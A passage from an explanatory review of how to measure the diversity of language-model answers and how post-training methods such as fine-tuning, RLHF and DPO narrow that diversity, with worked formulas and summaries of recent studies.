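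Contradiction tests suit questions with opposing stances, such as whether to build the wall. They fail when answers differ without conflicting. Three reviewers who raise 24 unrelated problems with a paper may never contradict one another and so score 0, while two who disagree only about whether the study had 40 or 41 patients can score above 0. Counting unrelated pairs as diverse didn't help and lowered the correlation with content to 0.24. Classifiers also make mistakes on unfamiliar text. One that Frias tried separated faithful rewrites from altered ones fairly well on one set of texts (0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all on a separately written set (0.53).

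### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow a measure from ecology, where a forest counts as less diverse if one of its species makes up nearly all the trees. The Vendi score estimates how many completely different answers a set is equivalent to. For n answers, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1 for an answer compared with itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

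VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as 0. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.

Suppose four answers form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs. The first two rows of K are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the last two are (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) by K/4 gives (½, ½, 0, 0), which is half the original, so one eigenvalue is 1/2. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives another 1/2 in the same way, and the remaining two eigenvalues are 0. The score is

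exp(−½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½) = exp(ln 2) = 2

Four identical answers would score 1, four completely different ones 4, and three copies plus one different answer 1.75.

The Vendi score detects duplicates that an average distance can miss. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that invent molecules, and one of them ranked among the most diverse by the average distance between its molecules but last by Vendi score. Most of its molecules were unlike one another, but they included clusters of exact or near copies.

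A Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarities used to compute it. In the Hivemind data, answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Four answers with that similarity between each pair get a Vendi score of 2.2. If a person instead sorts the answers by idea and enters a similarity of 0 for each pair, because all four ideas differ, the score is 4.

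The formula itself can also give a wrong score. If two vectors point in opposite directions, their cosine is −1, the eigenvalues of K/2 are 1 and 0, and the score is 1, the same as for two identical answers. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a milder case, in which moving one of three points further from the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Such errors should rarely matter for text, since even replies to unrelated prompts have a cosine slightly above zero. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also list three properties that any diversity measure should have, such as rising whenever the distances rise, and show that no measure in use has all three. They construct two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical.

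### Choosing the unit

Before choosing a formula, a researcher has to decide what counts as one answer. The unit might be the wording, a claim, a stance or an error. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked models to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know many others. Nothing is missing from these answers if the unit is the conclusion, but every other proof is missing if the unit is the method. The categories of functional diversity help researchers choose a unit for ordinary requests. The natural unit is the error for a panel of forecasters and the criticism for a panel of reviewers.

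Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measure how varied the claims in models' replies are. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, used another model to split the replies into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that imply each other. Their score is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. It equals the Vendi score when any two claims are either identical or completely different.

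By this measure, diversity rose in most model families between late 2022 and 2025, though every system remained less diverse than the top web pages from a Google search. This rise is consistent with the Hivemind results, because newer models can include more distinct facts in an essay about a historical event and still compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor.

Taking the same number of claims from each model can understate how much their diversity differs. Suppose one model has 50 equally likely claims to make about a topic and another has 5,000. A sample of 200 claims will contain about 49 different ones from the first model and 196 from the second, so the second looks 4 times as diverse when it is 100 times as diverse. Wright and colleagues instead estimate what share of each model's full range its sample has captured, mainly from the number of claims that appear only once. They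 then shrink the samples that captured a larger share until all the shares are equal.

### Setting a quality filter

If ten models answer that 196 has nine divisors and an eleventh wrongly answers twelve, every measure of variety goes up. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can get a high Vendi score and recommend reporting quality alongside the score. Poor answers can also make a measure less accurate. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), the accuracy of word-based measures dropped below 40 percent in some tests on low-quality text. Tevet and Berant noticed that human raters had the opposite bias, giving low diversity marks to sets that were varied but badly written, so they had raters judge quality first and then ignore it when judging diversity.

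Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use a score that discounts implausible answers. They show a base model the answers one after another and record how hard the last one is to predict from the rest. Random text is always hard to predict, so they multiply the result by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own, according to the base model. Noise then scored about 0.05, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 for sensible answers containing three ideas. But with one of the two base models, scrambled sentences built from several templates scored 0.29, more than the sensible answers. Plausible answers can also be wrong, and the researchers warn that a set of responses can be diverse and still "fail uniformly".

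On questions with known answers, evaluators can remove every wrong answer and measure the variety among the rest. On questions of values, they should remove only replies that are incoherent or factually mistaken. Using another language model to judge quality is risky here, because it may mark down an unusual answer for differing from its own.

### Choosing a comparison group

A similarity score also needs a human baseline, and most studies get one by paying people to do the model's task. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) argue in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* that this makes people look more alike than they are. Shared instructions push participants towards the same choices, so a study partly measures the effect of its instructions.

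The study used readers who had no instructions. On Glasp, a platform for highlighting web pages, people mark sentences for their own reasons and don't normally see one another's marks. The study took 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents and had 18 models from 11 developers rank each document's sentences by importance. It counted the top fifth of each model's ranking as that model's selection, and if a reader had marked more than a fifth of the sentences, it randomly cut the reader's set to that size.

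Two readers may overlap simply because both prefer early or short sentences. If A and B are two sets of b sentences, the study therefore calculates

excess agreement = (|A ∩ B| − expected overlap) / b

where the expected overlap comes from swapping each sentence for others of similar length and position.

| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 |
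| Any two of the 18 models (median) | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o asked twice | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice | 0.272 |

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picks 14. Two readers have about 4 picks in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 have about 9. Of the 153 pairs of models, 99 agreed clearly more than pairs of readers did. No model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with one another, and the same was true of four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

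How much more the models agree with each other than readers do depends on how their choices are sampled. A model's set contains its top choices, while a reader's is a random sample of everything they marked. When the researchers sampled the models' choices randomly too, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap.

The readers also had different purposes, while the models all had the same one. When a model was asked instead to predict what a reader would mark, its agreement with its original choices fell to 39 percent of the level it reached when given the original task again. Some of that drop may come from the model doing the new task badly. Still, comparing models with uninstructed readers probably exaggerates how alike the models are by nature, just as comparing them with instructed participants understates it. Testing whether a model can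 replace a survey participant requires instructed people as the baseline, but uninstructed readers are the better baseline for studying what happens when AI summaries replace people's own reading.

### Predicting shared mistakes

A measure of diversity is more convincing if it predicts something that matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences between models' chat replies predict which models will give the same wrong answers in exams. Their score uses file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined together, the distance is

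NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Replies that share more patterns compress to a smaller joint file, which makes the distance smaller.

Length and the mix of characters also affect compression, so the researchers shuffled the bytes of every reply, which changes only their order. They then used the distances between shuffled replies to predict the distances between the real ones. The score is the part of the real distance that this prediction doesn't account for, averaged over 100 open-ended prompts. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, although it measures patterns in text and can't show how a model works inside.

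Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, model pairs with higher scores tended to share fewer wrong answers. The correlation was consistent but weak, averaging −0.22 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and embedding distance. It shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 when they used two stronger embedding models for the control, though it weakened less for other versions of the score. Embedding distance alone had almost no correlation with shared wrong answers (−0.02).

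The practical benefit was modest too. Teams of five models chosen for a high score gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally accurate teams. Choosing a team this way needs no exam results, so it is useful for tasks without an answer key.

Tieman and Markou suggest that the effect is small partly because there is little diversity to use. The models came from 20 providers, yet the embedding distance between any two ranged from 0.159 to 0.388. Without human replies to the same prompts, it is hard to say how narrow that range is.

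### Whether a score can recognise noise

Suppose there are two panels, each with two models that answer the same yes-or-no question ten times. In the first panel, one model always answers yes and the other always answers no. In the second, each model answers yes five times and no five times. Both panels produce ten yeses and ten noes, so any measure computed only from the pooled answers gives them the same score. The Vendi score, for example, is 2 for both.

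Recording which model gave each answer distinguishes the two cases. The entropy of the pooled answers is 1 bit in both panels. This total is the average entropy within each model plus the entropy that comes from differences between models. The full bit comes from differences between models in the first panel and from variation within each model in the second.

That still doesn't separate principled disagreement from noise. A model can be perfectly consistent just by always picking the first option, while a model whose answers vary may have good reasons. A score computed only from a set of answers can't make this distinction, which depends on what would change each answer, so a researcher still needs the tests used to sort the sea-wall advisers.

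### Designing an audit

Suppose a city wants to know whether five models give meaningfully different advice on ten planning questions. A sound audit could go as follows.

1. **Decide what to count.** The city fixes the unit, the quality filter and the comparison group before seeing any answers. Here the unit could be the recommended option together with the main reason for it.
2. **Sample repeatedly.** Each model answers every question many times, in separate conversations. An answer that a model gives 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in 20 runs, but less than a 1 percent chance of being absent from 100.
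3. **Reword the questions.** Using five wordings with 20 runs each provides the 100 answers and shows whether the stance survives a paraphrase or a new order of options. In the highlighting study, GPT-5.4 kept 91 percent of its self-agreement when the researchers paraphrased the prompt.
4. **Test the reasons.** The city asks each model for its main reason and, as with the sea-wall advisers, checks that the recommendation responds to changed facts but not to empty objections.
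5. **Collect human answers.** One group of residents answers the same prompts, and a second set of views comes from letters that people had already sent to the council. People and models should contribute equally many answers of similar length, and the city should select them in the same way.
6. **Check the measure.** Reversals in nearly the same words and paraphrases in different words, like those Frias wrote, show whether the chosen score follows meaning. People should also check a sample of any grouping that a model has done.

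The audit needs 5,000 model answers, which are cheap to collect. Most of the money and time will go to the human answers and checks. The city should report variety within models, variety between models, stability and quality separately, because a single total would not show which of them had changed. It should also publish the raw answers so that others can repeat the analysis with a different unit, as critics of the Hivemind study did when they sorted its metaphors by idea.

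## How training narrows a model's answers

Assistants give much less varied answers than the base models they come from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 family of models through training and found that the finished assistants kept only about a third of the base model's variety. Some of that loss is intended, since base models produce many errors and much nonsense. But post-training also makes some good answers rarer. A short calculation shows how this happens in preference training.

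### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Developers who use RLHF want answers that score well with the reward model. They also want the model to stay close to the one they started with, which already writes fluent text, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from it. If π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training and r(y) is the reward for answer y, training maximises

E_π[r(y)] − b KL(π‖π₀)

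The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model has moved. The number b sets the penalty for moving, so a small b lets the model change a lot for a small gain in reward. Papers usually call this number β, but some use β for its inverse, so all values of b below follow the formula above.

The best possible model for this objective is

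π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/b) and then rescales. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = b ln[Z π*(y)/π₀(y)], and substituting this into the objective turns it into

b ln Z − b KL(π‖π*)

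The first term doesn't depend on π. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π*.

Developers usually fit the rewards to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that if a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Putting this gap into the formula for π* gives the odds of A against B after training:

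π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/b)

This result comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). It also holds for DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A, 40 percent prefer B, and the starting model gives each equally often. The odds of A over B among people are 1.5 to 1. With b = 0.1, the odds in the trained model are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98 percent of the time. With b = 1, it gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the split among people. The table shows how often the model gives A for other majorities and values of b.

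| People who prefer A | b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a split of 51 to 49, which could easily result from who happened to do the rating, becomes 98 to 2.

The starting model also matters. If it gave B nine times as often as A, the same 60 percent majority would raise A to 87 percent with b = 0.1, but to only 14 percent with b = 1. Setting b to 1 therefore matches public opinion only if the starting model has no preference between A and B. If people are evenly split, training leaves the starting odds unchanged, whatever b is.

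Magnifying a majority can be useful when the minority has made mistakes. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 80 percent of raters pick the more accurate of two summaries and the rest misread the question, users are better off with a model that almost always gives the accurate one. But the calculation uses only the share p, so it treats careless clicks and principled objections the same way.

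The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real training stops short of it, so real models may be less concentrated. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b, so values of b aren't directly comparable between papers that scale their rewards differently.

### When the best result is a single answer

More data and computing power would not necessarily solve the problem. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that under common settings, the optimum itself puts nearly all the probability on one answer or a few similar ones. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with b = 0.001, which they describe as common, the better-rewarded answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

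GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can have one peak or several under either direction of the KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀) or KL(π₀‖π), depending on the rewards, the starting probabilities and b. Researchers have often blamed the direction for narrowing a model's answers, on the view that KL(π‖π₀) makes the model settle on one peak, while KL(π₀‖π) would make it cover all of the peaks.

One of the paper's examples has a common answer with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The common answer starts out about 6.7 times as likely. With the usual penalty, the two end up equally likely only if b is about 0.13. If b is 0.5, the common answer is still about four times as likely, and if b is 0.05, the rarer one is about 22 times as likely. A developer who wants both answers would have to set b within a narrow range, and that range would differ from one question to the next.

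Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty. The 2026 paper *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only opposing the collapse. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the final odds, because the formula depends only on the reward divided by b. A developer can preserve variety by making the penalty stronger, but the model then also keeps more of the bad answers that training was supposed to remove.

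### A preference for familiar text

In the cases so far, most raters preferred an answer because of something in its content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters also favour text simply because it is familiar, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

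Their model of the reward adds a bonus for familiarity, using the starting model's probability as a measure of how familiar an answer is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper also includes a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) The optimum then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/b) exp(r_true(y)/b)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α = 0.57 and b = 0.1, the power is 6.7. In the invented example where oak started at 60 percent, maple at 30 percent and pine at 10 percent, oak would rise to 99 percent, even though it is no better than the other two answers.

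The value 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores. People tended to rate the answer that was more probable under the base model as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

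The test shows that raters favour familiar text, but there are two reasons to doubt that the effect is as large as in the tree example. Correctness is only one part of quality, so a more predictable answer may have scored higher because it was clearer. The test also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula requires the total for the whole answer. These are the same for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, and the power drops from 6.7 to about 1.06. Typicality bias may therefore explain one-word answers better than it explains essays.

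Familiarity and quality are also hard to separate in practice. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that generated text tends to be worse when it is either very probable or very improbable. The paper also reports that AI judges prefer text they find easy to predict, which matters because developers increasingly use AI judges in preference training. It found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. This is some evidence against the worry that each generation of AI judges will prefer more predictable writing than the last.

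Sharpening can also help explain why different companies' models give the same answer. Suppose one base model gives oak, maple and pine probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and another gives them 50, 35 and 15 percent. If each model names one tree, they agree 42 percent of the time. After training raises both sets of probabilities to the power 6.7, they agree 91 percent of the time. This can happen as long as oak was already ahead in both models, even if the companies share no preference data.

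### Rewards for correct answers

Developers now also train models with automatic rewards, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Because every correct solution gets the same reward, the formula multiplies their starting probabilities by the same number. This leaves their ratios unchanged, so a method that was ten times as common as another stays ten times as common, whatever the value of b.

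Removing errors doesn't by itself make correct answers less varied. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time, by method B 3 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. If training removes all the errors and keeps the ratio of A to B, A rises to 91 percent and B to 9 percent, so someone who wants to see both methods is better off.

B fares worse if the model never produces it during training. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, point out that training software can reward only the solutions the model happens to produce. In 16 attempts at this problem, A is almost certain to appear, but there is a 61 percent chance that B never does. If B doesn't appear, it gets no reward, and in their model of training it is treated like a wrong answer. With b = 0.1, its probability would fall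 from 3 percent to less than 0.001 percent. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They also prove that when the model produces every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it already had, which they call reinforcement bias.

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model would ideally keep its old distribution without the wrong answers, but a real network may be unable to represent that exactly. With a small b, training then pushes the network towards a distribution it can reach that contains almost no errors, and the easiest one to reach may put nearly all its probability on a single correct answer. This prediction is qualitative, so the paper doesn't estimate how much variety a particular model would lose.

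The harm shows up when users can make many attempts. Gai and colleagues note that models trained in this way improve less and less as the number of attempts grows, and sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many tries. For example, a trained model may miss a hard problem that only method B can solve.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

These mechanisms give little indication of how much each stage of training contributes in practice. Measuring that requires a copy of the model saved after every stage, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI released such copies of Olmo 3 along with the training data, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, from three lines that share a base model.

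- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned version of Think. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million further examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models, and then used DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
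- **RL-Zero** skipped fine-tuning and DPO. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. The table shows changes in average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

| | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
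|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training (DPO) began. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples, so if two teacher models solve most problems the same way, a model that learns well from them will too. When DPO began, Think had 38 percent of the base model's variety left, and DPO removed little more. Instruct still had 62 percent, and DPO removed over a third of that.

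Fine-tuning can also restore variety. Instruct started as a copy of the fine-tuned Think, whose answers had already narrowed, and training on additional examples restored a median of 40 percent of the variety Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of sources and advise developers not to rely on one or two teachers. Their explanation is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in format and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

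RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, but it also improved much less than the other lines. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56 percent of the time and the RL-Zero versions 50 to 61 percent, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. A model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety, so RL-Zero's result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of narrowing. The type of reward also mattered. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99 percent of the variety, while the versions trained on programming kept 88 percent.

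RL-Zero also tests the formula. Its developers used no divergence penalty, and a b close to zero should concentrate the probability on the answers with the highest reward. But variety hardly fell, probably because training stopped long before the optimum and because correct answers all earned the same reward. The formula shows the direction of training's effect better than its size.

Most of the lost variety was in content. On story prompts, Think's average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Making Think answer without its usual written reasoning lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but restored almost no variety, so the written reasoning didn't cause the loss.

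The variety of Think's answers fell most on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics (78 percent), and on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions (79 percent). Less variety on TruthfulQA would be an improvement if the models settled on the correct answers, but they often settled on the misconceptions. For every model, the majority of 16 answers was correct less often than the single most likely answer.

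On PRISM, less variety could mean that Think no longer expresses some views, but embedding distance can't show which ones. According to a classifier, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they implied one another, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think was expressing several coherent positions or was just inconsistent.

### Lost errors and lost answers

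Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the missing variety consisted mostly of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If training had removed only errors, the variety among correct answers would not have changed.

| Task | Share of the loss also found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
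| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The optimist is therefore mostly right about programming but mostly wrong about following instructions. The programming figures may also understate the loss, because embeddings are a poor guide to how programs work. The researchers compared the structure of correct programs and found that Think's were much more uniform.

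Quality rose sharply while variety fell. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, because its errors were scattered, but raised Think's by only 0.4. A single answer from Think was still more accurate than the base model's majority vote, at 93 percent against about 80, so the narrower model is clearly better for anyone who just wants the right answer.

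The trade-off is harder to assess for stories. An AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, while RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety and won only about half of its comparisons. But the judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for giving everyone much the same story. Although Think is the better choice for a single bedtime story, it may not be for a magazine that needs fifty stories.

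### Losing the other side of an argument

A narrow default would matter less if users could always get a different answer by asking for one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested part of this ability, called steerability, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They examined whether training a model toward one side of a disagreement also weakens its ability to take the other side on request.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas covering six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. Each dilemma has two reasonable answers, one for each side of a dimension. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of one dimension, then tested them on questions left out of the training data, including every question about work and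 family.

The tests measured three things:

- the default, meaning how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt didn't mention a perspective;
- steerability, meaning how often the model followed an instruction to take either side, counting a question only if it succeeded for both;
- recognition, meaning how often the model could pick out which answer matched a described side, again counting only successes for both.

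After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side by default on 100 percent of questions. Its steerability fell from 88 percent to 0.9 percent and its recognition from 76 percent to 11 percent. Results on the excluded topics were almost the same, so the model had learned a general leaning rather than a list of answers. The default is unsurprising because every training example favoured the same side. The fall in steerability is more worrying because none of the examples included a direction to ignore instructions.

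RLHF and DPO had similar effects, which grew stronger with a weaker penalty, as the formula predicts. In the RLHF runs on Llama 3.1, the trained side was the default on 52 percent of questions with b = 0.2, 69 percent with b = 0.05 and 90 percent with b = 0.02. Steerability and recognition also fell faster when b was smaller. These figures are less reliable than those for fine-tuning because the RLHF models put, on average, less than half their probability on the two letters that counted as answers.

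Dierking and colleagues asked whether the models couldn't identify the other side's answer or could identify it but wouldn't give it. In most cases where steering failed, recognition failed too, which suggests that the models couldn't identify the answer. But a model that has learned to pick the trained option whenever it sees two choices will fail both tests, even if training left its ability to identify the other side's answer intact.

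The free-text results support this more hopeful reading. When the researchers removed the options and asked Llama 3.1 to argue for the side opposed to its training, an AI judge scored its answers on a scale where 7 was full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model argued less strongly but still mostly on the requested side. The model's knowledge was probably never erased, since a small amount of further training on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability above 90 percent, while the model largely kept its default.

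Even so, when the prompt gave no perspective, the models' free-text answers moved about 70 percent of the way from neutral to the far end of the trained side, although the models had been trained only on multiple-choice questions. The experiments deliberately used extreme, one-sided training, with one run for each setting. Commercial assistants learn from many values at once, so the results show what can go wrong but not how much it has happened in those assistants.

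### Models that vary more than people

Training doesn't always leave a model with too little variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families with people. For each question they calculated the chance that two random answers match,

C = Σ p(y)²

and divided the model's figure by the human one. If people split 60 to 40, two of them match 52 percent of the time. A model that splits 90 to 10 matches itself 82 percent of the time, for a ratio of 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much.

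On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so the models' programs sometimes varied more than the human programmers' did. Errors may explain part of this, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable by the software that compared them.

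When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on people's answers, the median ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. They also proved that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of KL(people‖model), so a model that learns the human distribution closely enough must also match its variety. Fine-tuning therefore does not inherently narrow a model's answers. Think learned the narrow range of its two teachers, while a model fine-tuned on the answers of thousands of survey respondents learns a range closer to the public's.

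A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model's answers match people's opinions. If people split 60 to 40 and the model splits 40 to 60, the ratio is exactly 1, even though most of the model's answers give the minority view.

### How much of this is RLHF's fault

The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse comes in large part from an essay about a model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described how text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, kept giving the same answers with great confidence. Its title ended with "due to RLHF" until it emerged that OpenAI had used a different method. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The post found more collapse in that model than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied output than their base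 models.

Later studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after fine-tuning. Khoriaty and colleagues found that variety fell at every stage in a 7-billion-parameter model from the older OLMo 2 family.

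The training stage that narrows a model's answers most can differ even within one model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 42 percent and DPO by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent.

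Comparisons of finished models suggest that preference training is one cause among several. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tested ten open models on tasks such as choosing the colour that goes best with a word. Variety was mostly the same or lower in versions with preference training than in those without it, though some Gemma models were an exception. But on the colour task, no model, with or without preference training, came close to the variety of the human participants. Skobelev and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

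RLHF and DPO therefore cause a substantial part of the narrowing, but not most of it in every model. According to the calculation, they can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. DPO reduced variety in all four Olmo models that have separate figures for each stage, but fine-tuning reduced it more in three of them. A developer who dropped preference training but kept fine-tuning on the answers of two similar teacher models would still end up with a narrow model.

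That judgement rests largely on small models from one developer, which trained them with DPO rather than RLHF with a separate reward model. The companies behind the leading assistants rarely release copies of their models from each stage of training, so outside researchers can't tell which stage narrows those assistants' answers most.

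## Ways to preserve disagreement

To preserve disagreement, developers can change how they train a model, users can change how they ask for answers, and organisations can change how they collect and combine those answers. Only the first change requires a developer, but a better prompt can't draw out something the model never learned.

### Giving variety its own weight

The penalty in preference training does two jobs at once. The divergence KL(π‖π₀) equals H(π, π₀) − H(π). The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is large when the model writes text that was improbable under the starting model, and the entropy H(π) is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Because one number, b, multiplies both, a developer can't ask for more variety without also tying the model more closely to its starting point. Slocum and colleagues give entropy a separate weight, a, in a method they call Soft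 Preference Learning. Training then maximises

E_π[r(y)] + a H(π) − b H(π, π₀)

and the best possible model is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a)

Setting a = b gives ordinary preference training. In the earlier example, ordinary training with b = 0.1 turned a 60 percent preference for answer A over answer B into a 98 percent share for A. A's share is 88 percent with a = 0.2, 69 percent with a = 0.5, and 60 percent with a = 1, the same as among people. The starting model also has less influence when a is larger than b. If it gave B nine times as often as A, ordinary training with b = 1 would leave A at 14 percent, while a = 1 and b = 0.1 would bring it to 55 percent.

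The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and compared it with a DPO model at raised temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In a second test, they drew up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and scored the best one. On hard school problems, the method beat DPO by 10 percent and DPO at a raised temperature by 4 percent, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO was best.

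The method therefore suits difficult tasks in which someone can make many attempts and recognise a success. It is less convincing as a way to represent opinion. The best results came from values of *a* well below 1, perhaps because much of the disagreement in the data comes from careless ratings, which a high value of *a* also preserves.

### Rewarding rare answers more

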